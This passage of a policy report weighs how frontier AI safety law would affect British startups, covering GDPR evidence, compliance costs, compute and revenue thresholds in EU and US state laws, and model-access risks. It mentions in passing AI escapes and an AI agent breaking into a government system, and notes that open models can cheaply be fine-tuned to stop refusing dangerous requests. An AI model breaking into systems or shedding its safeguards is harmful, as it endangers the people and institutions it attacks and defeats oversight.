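The paper explains the fall with a simple fixed-cost model. A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost. Suppose an app is expected to earn £30,000 and cost £25,000. If the law raises the cost to £28,000, and limits on targeted advertising cut the expected revenue to £27,000, the developer won't build it.

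Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they abandoned would have been hits. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit to consumers would eventually be 32% lower than without the law.

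They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. When asked about the challenges of compliance, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% mentioned extra costs and 36% said they didn't know enough about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the damage because it reached only developers who were still in business.

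The headline figures could still be too high. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that handle Europeans' data, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Any other change in the Play Store that spring could be mistaken for an effect of the law. The apps that disappeared were probably also much less popular than average, since developers with many users have good reason to pay for compliance.

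Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They found that investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in US ones. The comparison allows for worldwide swings in venture capital, but it covers only the short run, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

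### What carries over to frontier AI

It seems that a new law can hurt even small firms that are exempt or comply fully, because customers who are nervous about it may buy from the biggest supplier. The harm to potential entrants also seems easy to miss, because nobody complains about missing out on a product that was never launched.

But the GDPR applied to businesses of every size. A frontier law on Kyle's model would apply to only a handful of companies, so it couldn't directly deter thousands of small developers. The GDPR also cut revenue, because it restricted the data that app developers used to sell advertising. In the German survey, more than a third of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A duty to test models or report incidents would cost developers money, but it wouldn't take away the product they sell.

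Scale matters too, because compliance costs of a few thousand pounds can stop someone from releasing an app they built at weekends but won't stop a company from training a $140 million model. The GDPR studies are therefore weak evidence against narrow duties on frontier developers, but fairly strong evidence against broad AI rules that treat every small firm as a developer.

### Rules that arrive through contracts and prices

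A safety rule can burden startups even if it doesn't apply to them. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* makes this argument about SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It says the bill was aimed only at the most resource-heavy models but would still have affected startups, because they build on those models.

Safety rules could raise the prices startups pay for AI models, but the increase seems likely to be small. If a developer with a revenue of £10 billion passed on all of a £2 million compliance bill, its prices would rise by 0.02%. A startup that spends £200,000 a year on the developer's models would pay another £40. Even if compliance cost £100 million, the startup would pay an extra £2,000, much less than it could save by switching some of its work to a cheaper model. Startups would suffer far more if the developer delayed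 a model or withheld it from Britain than if it raised its prices.

Contracts are the more serious problem. Under the Cyber Bill, operators of essential services will have to manage the risks from their suppliers, and many will do so by sending each supplier a long questionnaire. If a startup has 20 such customers and spends 40 hours a year on each one's questionnaire, it will spend 800 hours a year in total, more than twice what American officials expected a frontier developer to spend on its reports. The developer can publish one set of answers for all its customers.

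New duties could also lead developers to pass more of their legal liability on to startups, a practice the Joint Committee on Human Rights has already criticised. Parliament could prevent this by barring developers from transferring some of their duties by contract, just as consumer law stops shops from using contracts to remove their customers' rights. Such a law would remove a burden from application startups.

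Limits on open-weight models would affect startups that run and adapt such models themselves. SB 1047 would have made developers decide at the outset whether a model was safe and held them liable if they were wrong. Engine believes this would have discouraged them from releasing open models. Engine's reasoning is sound, since a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

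A British limit on open-weight models probably wouldn't change what a Chinese developer publishes, so its main effect could be to stop British firms from using models that their foreign competitors can still download. Startups would lose a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and with it some of their ability to bargain over price. Because the cost to startups could be large, Parliament should restrict open-weight models only if it has good evidence that the particular models are dangerous.

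### Having no clear rules is also expensive

ACT | The App Association, a trade body for app developers, told British policymakers in 2026 that AI policy could make building a product something that "only the largest firms can absorb". Yet it complained mainly about unclear rules. If regulators give inconsistent guidance or change it halfway through a project, small teams have to redo their work and guess what comes next. The association asked ministers to coordinate and simplify AI oversight.

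One of the German app developers told Janßen and colleagues that he had withdrawn several small apps partly because of legal uncertainty. Unclear laws can therefore do some of the same damage as laws that are expensive to comply with. British startups have been waiting for clarity about the law since July 2024, and the Cyber Bill's AI clause prolongs the wait.

Voluntary arrangements don't guarantee stability either. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* reports that Anthropic released two frontier models in June 2026 and took them offline later that week, after the Trump administration issued export control directives. Startups that had begun building on the models had to change their plans, and they could not have foreseen this from any statute or published procedure. Engine concluded that America needed a comprehensive and consistent federal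 approach.

This argument supports clear rules, but not necessarily more rules. A promise that Britain would never regulate frontier AI would also give startups certainty if investors believed it, but few would after the escapes and attacks of 2026.

### Would safety rules bring startups more customers?

The Business Committee's claim that rules build trust has some support from small businesses. At a hearing in June 2026, Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses said that worries about using AI securely, ethically and responsibly were stopping 27% of small firms from using it more (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Wilson wanted the government to regulate large models "upstream", at the developer, so that small firms could rely on them.

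Wilson's own example shows the limits of this argument. A fashion business considered using AI to design T-shirts but held back because it didn't know who would own the designs. A law on dangerous capabilities wouldn't settle that question. Wilson also said firms that use AI are more likely than non-users to think models give inaccurate answers. Those doubts come from experience, and AISI's cyber tests won't make chatbots more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic.

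A hospital has more reason to care about frontier safety. After an AI agent has broken into a government system, the hospital's board may refuse to give any agent access to its records, including one built by a British startup. A credible outside check of the model behind the startup's agent would give the board a reason to reconsider, and the startup could not afford to carry one out itself.

For smaller customers, Wilson suggested a "responsible AI essentials" scheme modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate. The scheme could help startups more than a frontier law would. If all 20 customers accepted the same certificate, the startup would answer one set of questions and save most of its 800 hours.

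### How big is the market for checking AI?

Any rule that requires independent checks creates work for the firms that carry them out, and some of today's AI testing firms are startups. The GDPR is a precedent. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled during 2018.

Frontier duties alone would create only a small market for outside testers. If ten developers each spent £2 million a year, all of it on outside testing, the total would be £20 million, about a fiftieth of what British AI firms raised from investors in the first quarter of 2025. Startups would have to compete with large accountancy firms for the work, and developers might hesitate to give a startup the confidential access that a proper audit needs.

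The market for AI testing would be much bigger if every company that uses AI had to buy checks, but then other startups would be paying the testing firms. The exports the Business Committee hopes for would avoid this problem, since foreign customers would pay. So would software that makes compliance cheaper. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that human experts won't be able to keep up with the number of AI systems and how fast they change, so developers will have to automate compliance. If a British startup could sell a tool that did in an hour what now takes a consultant a week, the fixed cost of compliance would fall for everyone, and small firms would gain the most.

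### What British startup bodies ask for

Startups' representatives often discuss regulation in general but have said little about duties on frontier developers. The Startup Coalition's AI Index, published in January 2026, urged the government to press ahead with sandboxes and dismantle laws that inhibit growth, according to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026). Hallas did not mention frontier duties when reviewing the King's Speech for founders in May, because the government had announced no bill on them.

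Vinous Ali, the coalition's deputy executive director, appeared at the same June hearing as Wilson. She doubted that Britain would win by developing its own large language model, and thought the country was most competitive in applications and in established industries such as finance and life sciences. She worried about startups depending on a single model provider. She said confidence and trust would be critical to adoption, but expected them to come from people using AI in hospitals, schools and jobcentres. She didn't ask for a frontier law.

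The Startup Coalition supports some regulation. In written evidence on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, it praised Open Banking, which forced banks to share customers' data with rival services when the customers asked, and credited it with creating startups worth £4 billion. Startups like rules that bind incumbents and open a market to newcomers. Their view of a frontier AI law may depend on whether it also gave them something, such as protection from unfair contract terms.

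Older statements are more supportive of safety work. Around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, Hallas called the government's work on AI safety "vital" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Fix funding routes, reform visas and buy more chips*. Tech Nation's *UK's top AI founders recommend 4 impactful actions for government*, from the same period, argued that startups need regulatory certainty and praised the Financial Conduct Authority for judging firms by results. In August 2024, an opinion article in UKTN called Kyle's plan for a law on the most powerful models "a laudable goal", but raised the concern that politicians hadn't agreed on what they meant by AI.

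None of this shows that startups want a frontier law. They may not have thought much about a bill that ministers never published, and some would surely oppose it if they expected to lose access to new models. But when politicians say that startups fear such duties, they are mostly relying on complaints about other rules.

### Lost competition against prevented harm

Even if a law left Britain with fewer startups, it could be worth having. The GDPR studies can't settle this kind of question because they measure only the losses. Janßen and colleagues quantified the loss of apps to consumers but didn't measure the gain in privacy.

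Travers Smith quotes an estimate that cyberattacks cost the British economy almost £15 billion a year. If duties on ten developers cost £20 million in total, preventing about £1 in every £750 of that damage would cover that cost. However, the NCSC's account of the recent attacks suggests that testing new models would have prevented few of them. The case for the duties therefore depends more on preventing rarer and larger disasters, whose probability nobody knows.

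The harm from lost competition is just as hard to estimate. A narrow law would deter very few companies, but one of them might have been the next DeepMind, and as with the apps, nobody can identify the future success in advance. Still, a founder trying to raise hundreds of millions of pounds to train a model in Britain faces bigger obstacles than a safety audit, including expensive electricity, copyright claims and American rivals that can pay researchers far more.

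If a broad law required 3,000 application startups to spend £50,000 each a year, it would cost them £150 million a year in total, more than seven times the cost of the narrow law. Most of that money would go on checking products that couldn't break into a well-defended network or help anyone build a weapon. Some of those products could still harm their users, and rules for medicine, finance or employment may well be worth the expense. But Parliament would need to justify those rules by the harm the products do, rather than by GPT-6.2 Astra's results on a cyber range.

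## Size thresholds that spare smaller developers

Parliament could exempt small developers from a rule entirely by setting a threshold of computing power, revenue or users below which the rule does not apply. A startup below the threshold would avoid the fixed cost of complying, however high. California's legislature wanted its law to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online library of AI laws. The exemption only works if a startup can find out cheaply that it is exempt, because a firm that has to pay a lawyer £10,000 to check has already borne part of the cost.

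### Four things a law can measure

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More computation usually produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so they know in advance which rules will apply. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Outsiders also struggle to check the figure because developers seldom publish it.

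Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. It is the easiest of the four to verify because accountants already audit it, but it is not directly related to how dangerous a model is.

A threshold based on user numbers suits everyday harm, since a chatbot with ten million users can mislead far more people than one with ten thousand, but it suits frontier risk badly because one user could be enough for a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act gives user numbers a minor role. According to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Act online, the EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is one of several criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to put a model under stricter rules.

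A threshold based on tested capability comes closest to measuring what worries people about frontier AI, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. A startup could spend millions on training and only then discover that it needed a safety team.

### The lines in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act formally treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) has such abilities. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps that number.

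The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. It can't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

California, New York and Illinois use two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google's revenue would therefore count towards Google DeepMind's total.

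New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computation. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted the revenue test in July 2026.

| Law | Lighter duties | Extra duties above the higher line |
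|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | From about 10^23 operations: technical documents, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | From 10^25: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | From 10^26: a basic report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, no false statements about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers | Revenue above $500 million: a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use |
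| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | From 10^26: as California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower protection | Revenue above $500 million: as California, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | From 10^26: as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue above $500 million: as New York, but with yearly registration, and a framework and annual independent audit from 2028 |

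The EU partly exempts open-weight models from its rules. A developer that publishes a model under a genuinely free licence does not have to write the technical documents or the information for firms that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption ends at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

The penalties differ more than the duties. In all three American states, the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine, although in California its employees can sue if it punishes them for speaking up. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since 2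 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's account of these fines does not include the lower ceiling that the Act gives small firms for other breaches.

New York also requires large developers to share the cost of its regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts universities in the state that are doing academic research. Illinois goes furthest in checking developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and gives developers that newly qualify as large 90 days before their first audit is due.

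### Estimating a model's training computation

For most language models, a developer can estimate the computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should be the number used per token.

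A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

That is just under the 10^23 at which the EU usually starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The larger model's training compute is more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a quarter of the American threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are within 30%. An error of that size could put the smaller model slightly over 10^23 FLOP, but the larger one would stay between the EU and American thresholds.

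At prices where a 10^26 training run costs about $140 million, the smaller model would cost roughly $120,000 to train and the larger one $33 million. A run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 would cost $14 million. If safety duties cost £2 million a year, the first year would add nearly a fifth to the cost of a training run at the EU threshold, but only about 2% at the American threshold of 10^26. The choice between the two thresholds therefore matters a good deal to a model startup.

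A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If a startup had all of Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips and each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the startup would cross the European threshold in 54 days and the American threshold in almost 18 months.

Besides the main training run, the Commission counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data the developer throws away. It also adds up the computation behind models that a developer merges, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training two halves of a model separately.

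### Four British firms under each rule

The four firms below are invented, and each represents one kind of British AI business. The three American states share a column because their size thresholds are the same.

| Firm | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Application startup: the Leeds company that drafts referral letters with Claude | No duties as a model developer, since Anthropic has them | None |
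| Model startup: trains the 200-billion-parameter model above, with revenue of £10 million | All the systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU | None, because the model is below 10^26 |
| Adapting firm: takes that same model, released with open weights, and trains it on 10 billion tokens of medical text | No duties as a model developer | None |
| Testing firm: examines other companies' models | None | None, but Illinois's audits could bring it customers |

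Only the model startup has duties, and only in Europe. The Leeds company might still have to follow the EU's separate rules for AI products, which depend on what the product does. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes July amendments that simplified the Act's paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, so Europe uses lighter duties as well as exemptions.

The adapting firm avoids a developer's duties because the European Commission usually treats a firm that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. The number of parameters is the same in both computations, so the firm can compare tokens. Its 10 billion tokens are 0.05% of the original 20 trillion. To exceed a third, it would need to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens, at a cost of around $11 million. It would then have to meet the systemic-risk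 duties, because the original model was already classed as posing systemic risk. For smaller models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier only has to document its own changes and new data.

The Leeds company could still acquire duties meant for a frontier developer if it replaced Claude with an open-weight model. Some developers forbid the use of their models in the EU. If a startup sells a product containing such a model there anyway, the Commission considers the startup to be the model's provider. Even a company with 12 staff could then acquire these duties, because the European threshold is based on the model, regardless of the firm's size. A British law could prevent this by adding a revenue test.

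### Computation gets cheaper and goes further

As chips improve, computation gets cheaper, and more small companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. Training methods also improve, so developers need fewer operations to produce the same ability. A fixed threshold therefore covers more harmless models each year and misses more dangerous ones. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability to a third every year. A model with that ability that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

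In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who takes the risks very seriously, also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new Act but had not done so by late July 2026.

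California must review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the reviewers can only make recommendations to the legislature. This process is slower than the European system but gives startups more warning of changes. The reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, which is often impossible at present. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS, used estimates by the research group Epoch AI and counted only three models above 10^26 operations of training compute in May 2026. None came from Anthropic or Google, and the true number was very likely higher.

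Some developers will keep just below a threshold. A 200-billion-parameter model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens, so its developer could stop at 8 trillion and lose very little quality. The Commission's margin for error also makes avoidance easier, since a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used slightly more than 10^25. Avoidance matters less at the revenue threshold, because a company earning $490 million is unlikely to turn away $20 million of sales to avoid a £2 million bill. Increasing duties in several steps would weaken the incentive to stay below each threshold, but every additional step makes the law harder for a small firm to understand.

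### Small models that can do serious harm

Governor Newsom gave this problem as a reason for vetoing California's earlier bill, SB 1047. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large models the bill covered.

Distillation makes this more likely. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the large model. New York's legislators considered a special category for distilled models but dropped it, and CSIS argues that the category would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

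The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is the better answer, since it doesn't depend on how the developer trained them. But it applies only to general-purpose models. The guidelines exclude a chess or weather model, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it does only one kind of task. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins would fall outside the rules, even if it could help someone make a weapon. The American laws also cover only models designed for general use. A British government worried about biological risks would need a separate rule for specialised biological models, based on what they can do.

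A threshold low enough to cover the cheap open-weight models that many attackers use today would also cover many more developers, some of them small.

### Startups with a billion pounds and no sales

Revenue is a poor measure of what an investor-funded company can afford. Suppose the British model startup raises £1 billion and trains a second model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes the startup a frontier developer in America, but with £10 million in revenue it does not count as a large one. It would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. It could easily afford to write a safety framework, hire an auditor and assess the risks of using the model internally, but it would not have to do any of the three.

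The American laws make this worse by using sales from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump from nothing to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. At the pace of 2026, developers would release several generations of models during that delay.

Spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a company can't train a frontier model without spending money, even if it has no customers. A bill in Michigan would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a particular model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous 12 months. Spending is harder to verify than revenue, since companies can get computing power in exchange for shares, but a regulator could ask for the contracts. Parliament could treat a developer as large if either its revenue or its spending was high.

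### Open-weight models that change after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, someone else can cheaply change what the model does. Training it to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. The EU's one-third rule therefore spares startups but tends to miss the modifications that matter most for misuse. Its underlying test, whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, is better. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

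California's law adds the computing power used in a model's original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning. A startup that lightly adapted an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations might therefore worry that it had become a frontier developer. The more natural reading is that only the startup's own computation counts, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". A British law should make this explicit, because a startup's investors may not want to rely on that interpretation.

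Parliament could exempt ordinary adaptation and separately prohibit publishing versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. The prohibition would not affect the hospital supplier. But it would be difficult to enforce against anonymous or foreign publishers, and security researchers would need an exception.

### What British proposals say about scope

No British government has published a numerical size threshold for regulating AI developers. The 2024 King's Speech, quoted by UKTN, promised requirements on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That wording could cover a company before it releases a model, which would help address the risks of the company's internal use. But "most powerful" could mean the top three models or the top thirty. Peter Kyle's phrase "ChatGPT-style models" is no clearer, because it describes a kind of product and would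 also include a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that cost $120,000 to train.

Labour's manifesto referred to a "handful of companies", which suggests that ministers could instead name the developers in regulations. Startups could then quickly check whether they were on the list. But companies could also easily lobby their way off it, so the Act would need to set the criteria for adding and removing names.

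The AI clause in the Cyber Bill applies according to a developer's customers, not its size, so it might cover a small startup but not a much larger developer. The regulations could still exempt small firms, as the existing NIS rules do for small online services with fewer than 50 staff. Lord Holmes's bill covers AI generally, so whom to exempt matters even more there. The Business Committee's ten gaps do not include where to set a size threshold.

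If Parliament legislates, the American thresholds are a sensible place to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, so the largest developers will be preparing most of the necessary documents anyway. A British duty to send the same documents to a regulator would add little work. Parliament could add a spending test and let the regulator designate a smaller model when there is good evidence of a dangerous ability. It could also require ministers to give several months' notice before lowering a threshold, so that a startup doesn't become subject to the law halfway through a training run.

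If the UK copied the European threshold instead, its rules would cover more models, including some well behind the frontier. The startup with the 200-billion-parameter model would face the full duties even if it sold only in Britain, and it is the sort of company the Sovereign AI Unit was set up to help.

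## Would British rules cost Britain access to new models?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that he opposed a legal duty to test frontier models because it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that Reynolds also thought no country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away".

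The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before their commercial release, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds accepted that the models pose security risks but said that a law meant to slow AI down could leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with them. This argument has some merit. In an example Smith gives, people using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

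A testing duty would limit Britain's access to new models only if it made a British launch slower or more expensive. Developers would also have to choose to skip Britain or launch there last, even though they could comply, and the British market would have to be small enough that they would not miss it. If all of that happened, application startups would probably suffer most.

### What a developer would gain by staying away

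If AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November had been compulsory, it would not have delayed the launch. Compulsory testing would cause delay if a regulator had to approve each model, or if models had to queue for testing. A queue is quite likely, since Metreweli put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and the world's spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, or over £25,000 for every £1 AISI gets. Parliament could limit the wait by letting developers launch if the testers hadn't finished within, say, two weeks.

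The cost of testing is a poor reason for a developer to leave Britain. Britain produces roughly 3% of the world's output. If a developer with £10 billion in annual revenue made the same share of its sales there, leaving would lose it £300 million a year and save it a compliance bill of perhaps £2 million.

Fines are a better reason for a developer to withhold a model. Under the Cyber Bill, the same developer could be fined up to £400 million for one serious breach, which is more than its annual British sales. A regulator would very rarely impose the maximum, but a cautious company might hold a model back until it knew how the regulator would behave. Parliament could base the fines on British turnover instead, but that would weaken the deterrent.

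Developers may also worry that other countries will copy Britain. If 30 countries each wanted four days with a model, one after another, the last would finish after four months. Medicines already have this problem, since drug companies often apply in the largest markets first. That makes them an awkward comparison for Metreweli. Britain has responded to the problem by letting its medicines regulator rely on approvals by trusted regulators abroad, under a new procedure since 2024. A testing law could accept American or European results in the same way.

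There is some evidence that developers would tolerate a duty. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some of them that "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But this is a politician's summary of private conversations, and a company can want the US government to intervene without wanting the British government to do so. Liam Byrne, who was questioning Burnham, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

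Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that most frontier companies have already agreed to much of what a safety law would require, in the voluntary principles they signed in Seoul. If so, a law would change little for a company that keeps its promises, though it would matter more to one that wants to remain free to stop keeping them.

### Byrne's reply

Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, as the rules on data protection and online safety show.

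Reynolds makes two claims, and Byrne's reply deals with only one of them. The first is that a British law can't restrain an industry based in the United States and China. That is true of a law meant to slow AI everywhere, because Parliament can't stop a company from training a model in Texas. A duty to test the models on sale in Britain has a much smaller aim, and it can work as long as the seller is willing to do business in Britain.

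The second claim is that developers might not be willing to sell on Britain's terms. Parliament can set terms, but developers don't have to accept them, so Byrne has to rely on the value of the British market. The EU has around 450 million people and Britain around 69 million, and a developer that would reluctantly comply with EU rules might not bother with British ones. Reynolds's argument gets stronger the more British tests differ from those required elsewhere, so Britain could reduce the risk by asking mostly for documents and test results that developers already prepare for the EU or California.

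### The record of 375 releases

Developers have sometimes kept models out of Britain. The most useful evidence on how often this happens is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The study compares each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

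| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Rough number, out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The two rough numbers add up to 67, close to the 68 cases in the study, so the study seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. If regulation explained the same share of the British cases, it would account for about 21 late or missing releases in eight years. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers think regulation was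 a bigger obstacle in the EU.

These judgements depend on what companies said in public. A company whose product isn't ready may blame a regulator for the delay, so 56 could be too high. The study also counts minor and major models equally. To check whether this matters, the fourth row of the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. It shows that Britain never had to wait for the best model at the time.

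The delay to Claude 3 Opus in Europe would have done little harm to startups, because only the web version was late. The API, which developers use to build products on the model, opened in Europe and America at the same time.

The second step of Reynolds's argument has some support, because regulation sometimes leads developers to hold models back. But most British launches happened on time, and delays became rarer. GovAI suggests that companies got better at compliance and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators may have helped by explaining how the law applied.

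### Why data protection is a poor guide to testing

The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plans to train on British users' public posts after the Information Commissioner's Office raised concerns. It resumed them that September after changing its approach, but didn't resume in the EU until 2025. Data protection law affected models that handle images, sound or live video more than those that handle text.

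Smith cites the 7% figure as a warning against the AI clause in the Cyber Bill, but it is weak evidence against the clause because it mostly reflects a different kind of law that Britain already has. A developer that has trained a model on data it had no right to use can't easily remove the data, and may have to retrain the model or stay out of the market. With a safety test, the developer has to change the model only if the test finds a problem.

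In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asks policymakers only to treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules. That seems right, and it would apply to a testing duty too.

The study can't show that safety laws are harmless either. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a model, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data. The European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the data ended. A developer might well ignore duties that can't yet be enforced, but hold a model back once it can be fined.

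Release dates since August are therefore better evidence than those from the previous eight years. Britain is a good comparison for the EU because it has similar data protection laws but no duties on frontier developers. Neither had any delays to public releases in early 2026. If new models started reaching Britain weeks before the EU, the AI Act would be an obvious possible cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new flagship models since enforcement began, so researchers can already start comparing release dates. One or two late launches wouldn't show that the Act was responsible, since a shortage of chips can also delay a release.

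Even a clear result would leave some doubt about Reynolds's law. The EU makes developers evaluate their own models and lets the Commission inspect them, but it doesn't require an independent body to test each model before release. British ministers would have to guess how much worse developers would find mandatory independent testing.

### AISI's early access

Officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This could happen even if every model still went on sale in Britain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

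Evidence from Europe gives the officials some support. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An Act could force a developer to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to force the developer's engineers to explain what they were worried about.

This strengthens the case for keeping AISI separate from any regulator. It is a weaker argument against having a regulator at all, because developers faced no threat of British enforcement in September. AISI still lost early access then, when the White House asked to go first.

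### The models Washington switched off

Britain's most serious loss of access to models in 2026 resulted from a US order, not from British or European regulation. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic found this so difficult to comply with that it suspended the models for everyone, according to RUSI.

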